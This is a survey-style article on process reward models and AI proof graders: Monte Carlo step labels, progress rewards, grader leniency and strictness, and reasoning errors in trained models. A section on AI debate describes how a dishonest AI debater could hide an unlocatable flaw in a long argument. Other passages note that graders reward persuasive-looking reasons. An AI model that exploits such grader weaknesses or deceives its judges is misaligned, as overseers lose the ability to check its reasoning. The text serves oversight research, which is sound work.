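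They trained their PRM on hard labels for about 440,000 solutions to school and competition problems, using N = 8. To check the method, they labeled 160 steps from primary-school arithmetic by hand. With four continuations per step, the hard labels matched the hand labels 86% of the time.

The match got worse with more continuations, which Wang, Li and colleagues attributed to false positives. Suppose a step is false, but each continuation has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer. The chance that at least one of N continuations does so is 1 − 0.9ᴺ, which is 34% for four continuations, 57% for eight and 99.9% for 64. Sampling more therefore makes the hard label more likely to be wrong, even though it makes the soft label a better estimate of the 10%.

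Writing the continuations takes the most computing. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents OmegaPRM, a method that reduces this work with a binary search. If a 16-step solution has a wrong answer, the program tests step 8 first. If any continuation from there reaches the right answer, it looks for the first error in steps 9 to 16, and otherwise in steps 1 to 8. Four such tests locate the error, while testing every step would take 16. The program also reuses the continuations as new solutions to search. Together, the two techniques produced 75 times as many labels for the same amount of computing.

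The search works only if continuations don't recover from errors. Suppose the error is in step 5, but one continuation from step 8 corrects it. The program then searches the second half and marks a step there as wrong, though that step may be fine.

### A false step that scores 6/8 and a true one that scores 0/8

Suppose a solver is asked for the largest whole number that divides n² − 1 for every odd n, which is 8. The solver sets n = 2k + 1 and wrongly writes n² − 1 = 8k(k + 1). A model then continues from this step eight times. In six continuations, it tests the formula on n = 3, gets 16 instead of 8, corrects the formula to 4k(k + 1) and answers 8. In the other two, it uses the formula without checking it and, because k(k + 1) is even, answers 16. The false step gets a soft label of 6/8 and a hard label of 1.

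The opposite can happen with the earlier problem about f(2016)/2016. A solver applies the first inequality three times and gets f(x+12) − f(x) ≤ 6(x+5), which is true and key to the proof. Finishing the proof still requires recognizing that this upper bound equals the lower bound given in the problem, and adding up 168 equalities. If all eight of a weak model's continuations miss that the bounds are equal, the step gets 0/8. The unjustified guess that f is quadratic could easily get 8/8, because the rest is routine algebra and gives the right answer, 504.

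A stronger model might finish the proof every time, which would raise the label on the true step from 0 to 1 even though the step hadn't changed. It would probably also repair the false formula more often. The label therefore measures the chance that one particular model will reach the answer from this point, which reinforcement learning researchers call a value. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that a PRM should judge the step already written, but that training on Monte Carlo labels makes it partly a value model, which predicts how the solution will turn out.

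### How much the labels depend on the model

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compares hard labels with the human labels in PRM800K, using seven Qwen models to write the continuations. Agreement ranged from 61.0% to 66.5%, well below the 86% that Wang, Li and colleagues found on easier problems. Larger models didn't give better labels. Labels from a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters matched the human labels 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.5% for a mathematics model with 1.5 billion. This is plausible because a more capable model fails less often after a correct step but also reaches the right answer more often after an incorrect one.

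The researchers correct the two kinds of mistake separately. For false steps that score well, a language model applies the grading prompt described earlier, so a successful continuation counts as a failure if it had to fix the step. In the example above, all six successes would become failures, and the false formula would score 0/8. With a small model as the judge, agreement with the human labels rose to between 66.7% and 69.3%, so almost a third of the labels still differed.

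Reading the continuations doesn't help with a true step that scores 0/8, because a later failure doesn't show whether the step was sound. For these steps, the researchers use the PRM itself. They train it on the corrected labels, have it score every step, and replace any label that differs from the PRM's score by more than a set limit. Then they retrain the PRM and repeat the process, lowering the limit each time.

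The *ProcessBench* score is the harmonic mean of two rates: how often a PRM finds the first error in a faulty solution, and how often it passes an error-free one. On this benchmark, the PRM scored 30.4 with plain Monte Carlo labels, 44.3 after the judge's corrections and 57.4 after the repeated training. In one solution, the solver treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The PRM's score for that step fell from 88.9 out of 100 to 35.8. In another solution, its score for a step that correctly converts the base-3 number 212 to 23 rose from 40.3 to 89.1.

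The gains were smaller when the PRM chose among eight solutions. It picked a right answer 71.5% of the time with the plain labels and 75.9% after both corrections, but a majority vote, which needs no PRM, got 75.8%. Letting a PRM override its own labels is also risky, because its confident mistakes become part of its next training set.

### Why choosing by final answer hides the problem

Zhang and colleagues, who work on the Qwen models, compared three sources of labels. They labeled the same 860,000 solutions with Monte Carlo sampling and with an AI judge, Qwen2.5-72B, and used PRM800K for human labels. They then trained a PRM on each set of labels. The last column of the table shows how often each PRM chose a solution with the right answer from eight, averaged over seven collections of problems.

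| Source of labels | Solutions | *ProcessBench* score | Right answers chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Humans (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The two measures rank the sources in opposite orders. The scores in the last column differ by only about a point, and a majority vote beat all three PRMs with 66.2%, so this is weak evidence that Monte Carlo labels are better for choosing solutions. The differences on *ProcessBench* are much larger. Monte Carlo sampling and the AI judge can also be compared more directly with each other than with the human labels, which are for different solutions.

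Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to what each measure rewards. When only the final answer counts, rejecting a solution with a right answer and a false step doesn't raise a PRM's score, and it lowers the score if the PRM picks a solution with a wrong answer instead. The researchers tested PRMs on the *ProcessBench* solutions that have a right answer but contain an error. On average, a PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data found the error in 3.8% of them, and one trained on PRM800K found it in 38.2%.

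This probably helps explain why the *Math-Shepherd* and OmegaPRM teams, who judged their PRMs mainly by final answers, both reported that their automatic labels beat PRM800K. The *Math-Shepherd* team also points out that its dataset was four times larger and that GPT-4 wrote the solutions in PRM800K, while the team's PRM had to choose among solutions from other models.

Some PRMs had in effect reverted to grading the answer. In four of the PRMs that Zhang and colleagues examined, the last step got the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. The last step usually states the answer, so these solutions' total scores depended largely on their answers.

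Multiplying the scores makes little sense for Monte Carlo labels. A sound solution to a hard problem might have a promise of 0.3 after its first step, 0.6 after its second and 1 at the end, as the model gets closer to the answer. The product is 0.18, although the final value shows that the solution succeeded. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score alone worked better for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product or the minimum worked better for those trained on human or AI judgments.

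They got their best results by keeping a solution only if Monte Carlo sampling and the AI judge put the first error at the same step, which left about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on this smaller set did about as well on *ProcessBench* as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels. A PRM with 7 billion parameters, trained on a larger collection filtered the same way, scored 73.5 on *ProcessBench* and chose right answers 67.6% of the time, which also beat the majority vote.

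Requiring the two methods to agree probably helps because they make different mistakes. A judge can accept a false step that reads well, and sampling can accept a false step that later text corrects. But the filter may also remove the cases where the grading standard matters most. If a step is true but lacks a reason, continuations from it tend to succeed, while a strict judge rejects it. The solution is then dropped because the methods disagree, which leaves few such steps in the PRM's training data.

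The teams disagree about whether soft or hard labels are better. Zhang and colleagues found little difference before filtering and a clear advantage for hard labels afterwards. They argue that a correct step should get a 1, however difficult the rest of the problem is. Requiring more than one success out of eight for a positive label made their PRM worse at every threshold they tried. Luo and colleagues, who didn't filter with a judge, found that a PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for one trained on hard labels.

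### The case for rewarding promise

Users sometimes need a step score to measure more than correctness. A program that searches for a solution has to decide which unfinished attempts to continue, and a step that only restates the problem is correct but gets the program no closer to the answer. Cinquin and Pleiss (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, used a Qwen PRM to guide such a search on 23 problems. The search showed no statistically significant improvement over generating complete solutions and choosing the one the PRM scored highest. The PRM's scores were poor estimates of the chance of success, and they became less reliable later in a solution. Even a PRM that judged correctness perfectly would estimate the chance of success poorly, but this one also did badly on unfamiliar problems, so some of its scores may have been wrong about correctness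 too.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that step rewards should measure how much a step changes the chance of success. Suppose the next step in a promising attempt lowers its chance of success by 5 percentage points, while the next step in a less promising attempt raises its chance by 20. A search that ranks attempts only by their resulting chances may keep the first and drop the second, even though only the second attempt's step helped.

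They measure this change with a separate model, the prover, which tries to finish the solution from before and after the step:

progress = (prover's chance of success after the step) − (prover's chance before it)

reward = (reasoning model's chance of success after the step) + α × progress

The number α sets how much weight progress gets. The prover has to differ from the reasoning model, because otherwise the progress term leads to the same training updates as rewarding the final answer alone. The prover also has to be moderately strong. A very weak prover fails whichever step it starts from, and a very strong one always succeeds, so neither can be used to measure progress.

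One way to build a prover is to let the reasoning model try K times and keep its best attempt. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, at least one of K succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. If a step raises q from 10% to 30%, the prover's chance with K = 4 goes from 34% to 76%, so the step earns 42 points of progress. With K = 32, the chance goes from 97% to nearly 100%, and the same step earns about 3. In the researchers' tests of search, K = 4 generally worked best.

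Searching with these rewards was over 8% more accurate than generating complete solutions and choosing among them with an outcome-trained reward model. In reinforcement learning on Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, adding these rewards to outcome rewards raised final accuracy by over 7%, and training needed about a sixth as many samples to match the accuracy reached with outcome rewards alone. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models, even though they soon outperformed it during training.

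Setlur and colleagues accept that progress isn't the same as correctness, but they reply that the purpose of a step reward is to produce more right answers, and that a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach one. This is a good reply if only right answers matter, and their results support it.

Their formula also makes clear what this choice gives up. Over a finished solution, each step's "after" is the next step's "before", so the intermediate values cancel and total progress is

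(1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong) − (prover's chance at the start)

A false step usually reduces the solver's progress, but a later repair restores it. Two solutions to the same problem that both end in the right answer therefore have the same total progress, even if one contains a false step. The progress term distributes the credit for the answer across the steps and adds no lasting penalty for false ones. The argument that process supervision teaches models to reason in ways people endorse therefore doesn't apply to this kind of reward.

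### Proofs have no final answer to match

Suppose the task is to prove that 8 divides n² − 1 whenever n is odd. The problem gives the conclusion, so nearly every continuation will end with it. A program that checks only the ending would give every step 8/8, including false ones. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a question with a known answer and would need adapting for open-ended tasks.

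A grader could judge each completed proof instead, but a reliable grader would reduce the need for the labels, and an unreliable one would introduce errors into them. A proof assistant could check continuations written in Lean, though the labels would then also depend on how well the model writes Lean.

Rewriting the task as a question with an answer doesn't solve the problem either. If the question is to find the largest number that always divides n² − 1 for odd n, a solver who claims divisibility by 8 without giving a reason will score well. So will one who argues that 8 must divide n² − 1 because 4 and 2 do. To reach the right answer from either step, a model only has to add that n = 3 gives exactly 8. As long as the claim is true, Monte Carlo sampling can't distinguish a justified step from one with a missing or bad reason, and most disagreements about grading standards concern such cases.

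### Learning to judge steps from verdicts on answers

Final answers can also be used to train a verifier without any continuations. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) had a model read a solution, reason about it in writing, label each step, and then predict whether the final answer was right. They rewarded only the prediction. They reasoned that checking the steps carefully would improve the prediction, so training would strengthen the checking too.

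After training on only 3,200 solutions, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 went from 60.3 to 85.2 on *ProcessBench*. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 79.4 and 79.3 without special training, while OpenAI's older o1-mini scored 87.9. Two earlier methods that also learn step scores from outcomes, but without written reasoning, reached only 45.3 and 41.5 with about 60 times as much data.

The written reasoning seems essential. When a related Qwen3 model gave its labels without reasoning first, training raised its score by 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 points with reasoning. Better problem-solving doesn't explain the gain, since training the same model to solve problems left its *ProcessBench* score about the same.

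Fan and colleagues support their idea with a result from information theory:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the amount of information that the written reasoning Z adds about the true step labels Y, beyond what the model already represents (R) before it starts to reason. On the right, H(D | R) is the uncertainty before reasoning about D, which is whether the answer is right. H_b(P_e) depends on how often the model predicts D wrongly, and H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty about D that would remain if one knew every step label. So if it is hard to tell at first whether the answer is right, the model ends up judging this well, and the step labels mostly determine it, then the reasoning must contain information about those labels.

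This guarantee is weak. An answer is either correct or incorrect, so the right-hand side can't exceed one bit, but identifying the first error among ten equally likely steps takes about 3.3 bits. The last term also grows when solutions with correct answers often contain false steps, as they do on hard problems. The evidence that the method locates errors therefore has to come from the experiments.

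In those experiments, an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, kept getting better at predicting whether the answer was right, but its *ProcessBench* score peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues suspect that the model had learned a shortcut for recognising wrong answers. Gains were smaller for AI agents that use tools, between 2.5 and 5.4 points on average, perhaps because an agent can fail by leaving something out without taking any clearly wrong step.

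The definition of a correct step comes from the prompt's instruction to reject a step that is "incorrect, unsupported, or depends on an earlier incorrect paragraph" and from the model's existing interpretation of "unsupported", not from the reward. Training on outcomes can make the model check more carefully, but it gives no direct feedback on how much support a step needs.

Two annotators with PhD-level training checked the judgments of one of the trained models on 60 solutions. The model located the first error correctly in 47. Its explanation of the error was accurate in 38 of those and wrong in the other nine.

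## How strict are AI graders compared with human ones?

An AI grader is too lenient if it passes steps that human graders reject, and too strict if it rejects steps that they pass. Researchers have found both faults, sometimes in the same model. A single accuracy figure can hide either fault, so it helps to look at the two error rates separately.

### Verifiers that accept almost every step

In 2025, Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers on the human-graded steps of Hard2Verify. The table gives the results for six of them.

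| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.4% | 10.1% |

The verifiers differ mostly in how many errors they catch. GPT-4.1 accepted nearly every step, so about 39% of the steps it accepted were incorrect. Since 42% of all the steps are incorrect, a step it accepted was only slightly more likely to be correct than one picked at random. About 14% of the steps GPT-5 accepted were incorrect.

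Much of this leniency seems to come from hasty checking. On a combined measure of accepting correct steps and catching incorrect ones, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B scored 61 at its lowest reasoning effort and 75 at its highest. The score would probably have risen less if the model had already been detecting the gaps but accepting them anyway. A majority vote among many quick judgments by a smaller model, gpt-oss-20B, didn't help.

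The instructions probably contributed too. The verifiers' prompt defined a step as correct if its content was correct and consistent with the problem and the earlier steps. The human annotators, who had reference solutions, also had to reject unfounded leaps and check the conditions of every theorem. A verifier could therefore follow its prompt exactly and still pass a true but unjustified step that an annotator would reject.

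Pandit and colleagues looked at cases where another model, Seed-OSS-36B, disagreed with the annotators, including two where it accepted a step they had rejected. In one, the solver showed that two expressions are equal at a single point and then treated their coefficients as equal. This is invalid, since x² and x are equal at x = 1 but have different coefficients. In the other, a proof by cases left out a case.

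Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues published newer scores on the same benchmark in October 2026. The scores are for whole solutions, which count as correct only if every step is correct. The measure, balanced accuracy, is the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of flawed ones rejected, so random guessing gets 50. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.0, GPT-5.6 Sol 85.5, Claude Sonnet 5 83.1 and Claude Opus 5 81.0.

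GPT-5 scored 89.7 on this measure in 2025, but that doesn't show newer models are worse graders. The prompts differed, and only 42 of the 200 solutions are fully correct, so changing the verdict on one of those 42 moves the score by 1.2 points.

Balanced accuracy also doesn't show whether a grader errs more by rejecting correct work or by accepting flawed work. GPT-5 was too lenient on individual steps but erred towards strictness on whole solutions, wrongly rejecting 14% of the correct ones and passing only 6% of the flawed ones. Wrongly flagging one step is enough to reject a correct solution, while a flawed solution often has several incorrect steps, and the verifier has to flag only one of them.

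### AI judges of university proofs

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven AI judges with 48 human experts on more than 1,300 AI-written proofs. The proofs addressed 272 problems from ten subjects at late undergraduate and early graduate level. Graders scored each proof from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.9 counted as a pass.

The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%. DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts, at 72.2%, but only because its errors partly cancelled out. It passed 39.6% of the proofs the experts had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed. Even GPT-5.2 Pro, which the researchers call their strongest judge, passed 38.0% of the proofs the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of them.

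Some of these disagreements are about what kind of fault a proof has. Under the experts' scoring guide, a proof with one small oversight, such as an unexplained fact, gets 0.9 and passes, while a proof with one small error gets 0.75 and fails. A judge that found the same error as the expert but classed it as an oversight would therefore count as lenient.

The procedure may also have understated how well the judges can grade, because they had to give a score before justifying it. Models that don't reason before answering, such as Llama 4 Maverick, therefore couldn't work through the proof before scoring it. Fan and colleagues found that a verifier's written reasoning can matter a great deal.

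Gonzalez and colleagues report that the experts penalised missing assumptions, false premises and conclusions that didn't follow, while the AI judges often gave partial credit for persuasive structure. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max gave slightly higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting (correlations of about 0.16), but GPT-5.2 Pro did not.

The bias also depended on the subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 higher than the experts on average, and Qwen 2.5 Max scored them 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, Grok 4 scored them 0.15 lower and DeepSeek-V3 0.14 lower. The researchers think this is because human experts accept unstated steps in standard contour integrals, which are routine for specialists, while the AI judges require the derivation. DeepSeek-V3 was lenient overall, so a judge that is lenient on average can still be too strict in some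 subjects.

### AI graders that want every step written out

Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, found that an AI grader was stricter than teaching assistants. A graduate assistant, an undergraduate assistant and a system built on OpenAI's o3-mini each graded the same 30 students' answers to a five-part proof problem from an undergraduate computer science course, choosing from a fixed list of quality levels.

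The human graders gave solutions the same quality level 86.7% of the time. The AI system agreed with the graduate assistants 67.3% of the time and with the undergraduates 62.7%. The gap was largest on the last part, where the humans agreed with each other on 93% of answers and the AI system agreed with each of them on only 33%.

When the two human graders disagreed, it was often because one had missed an error. The AI system often found the real mistakes but treated them as more serious than the human graders did. It also marked students down for skipping steps the course allowed them to skip and for solving the problem differently from the instructor.

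The system was given the problem, the grading criteria, the instructor's solution and the student's answer. Unless one of these explained which steps students could skip, the system lacked that information. The assistants knew the conventions from working on the course. This was one problem in one course, and o3-mini is an old model, but a newer model would also need the course's conventions in its input.

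In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) found similar strictness in ProofGrader, a system they built on OpenAI's o3. It marks olympiad proofs out of 7 and takes the median of five attempts. They compared its marks with those of human experts on 435 AI-written solutions.

ProofGrader was sometimes too strict about trivial omissions and slips. In one solution, the writer mislabelled a point in an otherwise valid geometric argument, and ProofGrader treated all the later claims about angles and lines as unproven. In another, the writer made false claims, started again and gave a valid proof. The experts graded the final proof, but ProofGrader penalised the solution for the abandoned attempt.

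ProofGrader was about as likely to be too generous as too strict. Its mark was more than a point too high for 10.8% of the solutions and more than a point too low for 12.2%. One solution it marked too generously relied on an expression never being negative, although the expression is negative for some values. This error invalidates the argument, but ProofGrader treated it as a missing justification. It also gave too much credit to an elaborate proof whose writer never checked the condition the method requires.

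### How can one grader make both mistakes?

A possible explanation is that the grader responds to how complete a proof looks. A false step can look like any other until someone checks it. But a skipped step can be easy to see without understanding the mathematics, because one line contains something that the previous line doesn't support.

Step 3 of the odd-number proof visibly jumps from a factor of 4 to a factor of 8, so a grader of this kind might reject it, although the step is true and easy to complete. The same grader might pass the step if the solver gave the invalid argument from 4 and 2, because there would be a reason where one is expected. A solver who didn't know why the step was true would then do better to invent a reason than to leave it out. OpenAI's instructions to its human labelers have the opposite effect.

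This explanation fits ProofGrader well but Hard2Verify less well, because Seed-OSS-36B accepted a proof that omitted a case. The explanation holds only if we distinguish omissions that are visible on the page from those that aren't. A proof that handles three of four cases looks complete unless the reader works out that there should be a fourth.

Uncertainty could also produce both mistakes, because a grader that is unsure about a proof may give it a middling mark, which is too high for a bad proof and too low for a good one. Ma and colleagues found this pattern when they had o3 grade without a reference solution or marking scheme. Its marks were 1.7 points too high on average for proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points. For proofs that deserved 5 to 7, they were 0.8 points lower on average than when it had both documents. But uncertainty can't fully explain the mistakes, because a verifier that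 labels each step correct or incorrect can't give a middling mark.

### A test with planted errors

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors in them, such as imprecise notation and unjustified uses of lemmas. The resulting 48 solutions have expert marks out of 7. Because the proofs are otherwise polished, a grader that judges by appearance should be too lenient.

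The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 3-point difference counts nine times as much as a 1-point difference. Two human experts reached 0.76. The AI graders stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them.

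The table shows how far, on average, four models' marks were from the experts' when the models had both documents. In the first method, the researchers took the most common of 16 marks. In the second, the model wrote a case for every mark from 0 to 7 and then rated how fair each case was.

| Model | Most common of 16 marks | After arguing for every mark |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | +2.15 | +0.20 |
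| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.81 | −0.98 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +1.38 | +0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.62 | −0.60 |

With the first method, three of the four models were too lenient, as the explanation predicts, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash was too strict. With the second method, Qwen3.5-27B went from lenient to strict on the same proofs.

The setup had an even larger effect when the researchers turned off Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning mode. Its marks were then 1.54 points too high with the reference solution and marking scheme, and 3.40 points too low without them. After training on artificial examples, its marks without them were only 0.21 points too high on average. But agreement rose only from −0.11 to 0.06, so the model was still barely better than chance at telling good proofs from bad ones.

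These results suggest that leniency isn't a fixed trait of a model. They only partly test the explanation, because average marks don't separate planted omissions from planted falsehoods. A direct test would plant one of each at the same point in a proof and compare the marks.

### What do reference solutions and marking schemes change?

Ma and colleagues tested six models with and without two aids: a reference solution and a marking scheme that lists the points for each part of the proof. The table shows the results for o3.

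| What o3 could read besides the proof | Average error | Marks within 1 point of the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | +0.92 | 49.5% |
| Reference solution | +0.48 | 65.3% |
| Marking scheme | −0.38 | 72.8% |
| Both | −0.01 | 76.5% |

The marking scheme helped all six models more than the reference solution did. On one problem from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, o3 gave a proof 7 points without the aids. With them, it detected that an inequality the proof relied on can fail, and gave the proof 1 point. Of the 20 proofs where the aids made the biggest difference, 16 looked sophisticated but had fundamental logical errors.

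Adding the reference solution to the marking scheme raised the marks all six models gave. This corrected o3's excessive strictness but made Gemini 2.5 Pro more lenient, moving its marks from 0.15 points too high to 0.63 points too high. Reading a reference solution may make human graders overlook gaps too.

Some of ProofGrader's agreement with the experts comes from using the same marking scheme as them. When o3 graded with a newly generated scheme for each problem, the share of its marks within a point of the experts' fell from 76.5% to about 70%. The new schemes weren't necessarily worse, since the originals were also AI-written (by Gemini 2.5 Pro), but they probably divided the points differently.

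The aids helped less in the olympiad study, where they raised the kappa by only 0.06 on average. Some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini, agreed more with the experts without the aids. Ospanov and colleagues found that these models often couldn't follow the reference solution and made things up.

Stricter instructions have had mixed effects. Ma and colleagues told their graders to follow the marking scheme literally and penalise any deviation, which lowered the average marks of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 0.3 points. Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro stricter criteria, which penalised proofs for using advanced theorems without deriving them, but its correlation with the experts' scores only fell from 0.69 to 0.67. The experts had used the more permissive criteria, so enforcing the stricter ones should have made the model agree with them less. Either the model mostly failed to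 apply the new rules or few of the proofs broke them.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Reference solutions exist only for problems that someone has already solved. To judge a new argument, a grader has to rely on checking its steps, and for some arguments this may not be enough. In 2020, the AI safety researchers Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem in debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner. They found that a dishonest debater could build a long argument in which every step looked plausible, while its opponent knew the conclusion was false but couldn't find the flaw.

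Suppose N is the product of two secret primes, each about 300 digits long, and a debater argues that N is prime. If N weren't prime, it would have a divisor between 2 and √N. The debater claims that there is none in the lower half of this range and none in the upper half. One of these claims is false. If the opponent challenges a claim, the debater splits that half in two and makes the same claims about each part. After about 1,000 splits they reach a single number, and the judge can check whether it divides N. To expose the lie, the opponent has to pick the half that contains the divisor nearly every time, which amounts to factoring N. No known method can do this in a reasonable time.

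The opponent can also win here by using a quick test that shows N isn't prime without finding its factors. Most questions have no such test, so she can only say that the argument must be wrong somewhere. The judge can't accept that as a refutation, since a dishonest critic could say the same about a long, sound argument. Questioning the author may not help either, because the author may not know where the flaw is.

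Grading each step separately has the same weakness. Suppose one step in a 1,000-step argument is false and nobody can tell which. A verifier that marks every step correct is right on 99.9% of the steps, but it has approved an argument that fails.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks one and argues that its probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a human can judge.

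The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't show to be wrong, which it can do without finding the flaw. If it gives each of the 1,000 steps a 99% chance of being true, assuming the earlier steps are true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. A prover that doesn't know where the flaw is can't point to a step whose probability is clearly wrong, so the argument fails to convince.

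But the same estimates would also defeat a sound 1,000-step argument. Its prover could show that any one step deserves 100% instead of 99%, but correcting one estimate would hardly change the overall estimate. The proposal therefore assumes that true claims have stable arguments, meaning small errors in the probabilities of the parts barely change the probability of the conclusion. Under this assumption, the researchers proved that an honest debater can win without much more computing power than a dishonest one.

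An argument that combines many independent pieces of evidence can be stable because no single piece matters much, but a long proof usually isn't, since one false step can ruin it. For a proof of 1,000 essential steps, the estimator's typical error would have to be far smaller than one in a thousand. The human judge also has to decide the smallest claims correctly, which in a proof are the individual steps.

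## What do reasoning models learn from the way their steps are graded?

A grader's mistakes matter more in training than in selection. A mistake in selection at worst gives the user a poor solution when a better one was available, because the reasoning model doesn't change. Training makes the model more likely to produce highly graded solutions, so if the grader passes a certain kind of bad step, the model can learn to write more steps of that kind.

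Many studies of step grading test only the grader itself or its use in selecting among a model's solutions, as in the comparison of verifiers trained on LeanPRM and PRM800K. There is less evidence about training models with step grades, and much of it covers only final answers. For example, training with Setlur and colleagues' progress rewards produced more correct answers, but this doesn't show whether the reasoning improved.

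### Fewer reasoning errors behind right answers

In an early DeepMind study, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) checked the reasoning as well as the answers. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the primary-school problems in GSM8K, counted its wrong answers, and had people look for major mistakes in solutions with right answers. A step counted as a major mistake if it contained an incorrect statement or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the correct solution. A true step with no stated reason passes this test, so the study didn't measure gaps in the reasoning.

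The most outcome-based version of the model learned only from those of its own solutions that reached the right final answer. Other versions learned to imitate the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K, which the researchers count as process supervision because the model learns from every step. Some of these were then trained further against a reward model. With a PRM, the model proposed 96 candidates for each step, the PRM picked the best, and the model learned to imitate the resulting solutions.

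In the test, every version wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose one.

| Training | Selection | Wrong answers | Right answers with a reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | Outcome-trained model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
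| Imitation | Outcome-trained model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then PRM rewards | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Imitation, then outcome-trained rewards | Outcome-trained model | 12.7% | 3.4% |

In Uesato and colleagues' experiments with majority voting, the model trained on answers and the model trained by imitation got almost the same number of answers wrong, but the imitation model made far fewer reasoning errors. The paper's headline drop in reasoning errors, from 14.0% to 3.4%, instead compares an older Google model with one trained against a reward model that had learned only from final answers. For their own best results, Uesato and colleagues report reasoning error rates of 12.4% for training directly on answers and 3.8% for their best process-based method.

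These rates are rough. Two people checked each solution, and the table averages their verdicts. If an error counts only when both marked it, the 12.4% falls to 2.1% and the 3.8% to 0.5%. If one person's mark is enough, the rates rise to 22.8% and 7.1%.

Much of the improvement also comes from selecting among the model's solutions. For the model trained by imitation, using a PRM instead of a majority vote to select solutions cut reasoning errors from 11.4% to 3.5%. When the same model was also trained against the PRM, the rate was 3.8%. That training helped when the model wrote only one solution, reducing wrong answers from 41.1% to 34.4%, but the researchers report only final-answer results for this test.

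The outcome-trained reward model worked surprisingly well. Its scores agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model found it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to problems where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. In *ProcessBench*, over half of the right-answer solutions to the hardest problems contained an error, so outcome labels would probably be a worse substitute for step labels there.

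PRMs may also become less useful for choosing among solutions as reasoning models improve. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) found that separate PRMs gave little or no benefit with solutions by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and sometimes did worse than a majority vote.

### Multiplying, adding or taking the minimum

Step scores are usually multiplied together, which penalises detail. Ten steps scored 0.98 each have a product of 0.82, but forty have a product of 0.45, so a solution that makes the same argument in smaller steps can lose almost half its score.

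A PRM could avoid penalizing detail by giving smaller steps higher scores. Forty steps at 0.995 have a product of 0.82, the same as ten at 0.98. The penalty therefore depends on whether the PRM's scores rise when a solver splits a step. Using the lowest step score as the total removes the penalty, since forty steps at 0.98 would then score the same as ten at 0.98.

When Lightman and colleagues used step scores to choose among solutions, the formula for combining the scores made little difference. With neutral steps counted as correct, multiplying the scores led to a right answer for 78.2% of problems, and taking the minimum did so for 77.6%. With neutral steps counted as incorrect, the figures were 77.4% and 77.8%. But all the solutions came from one fixed model. A model in training can change how finely it divides its argument, so a bias in the formula that is harmless in selection could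 grow. This is an inference, because the study didn't use the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions.

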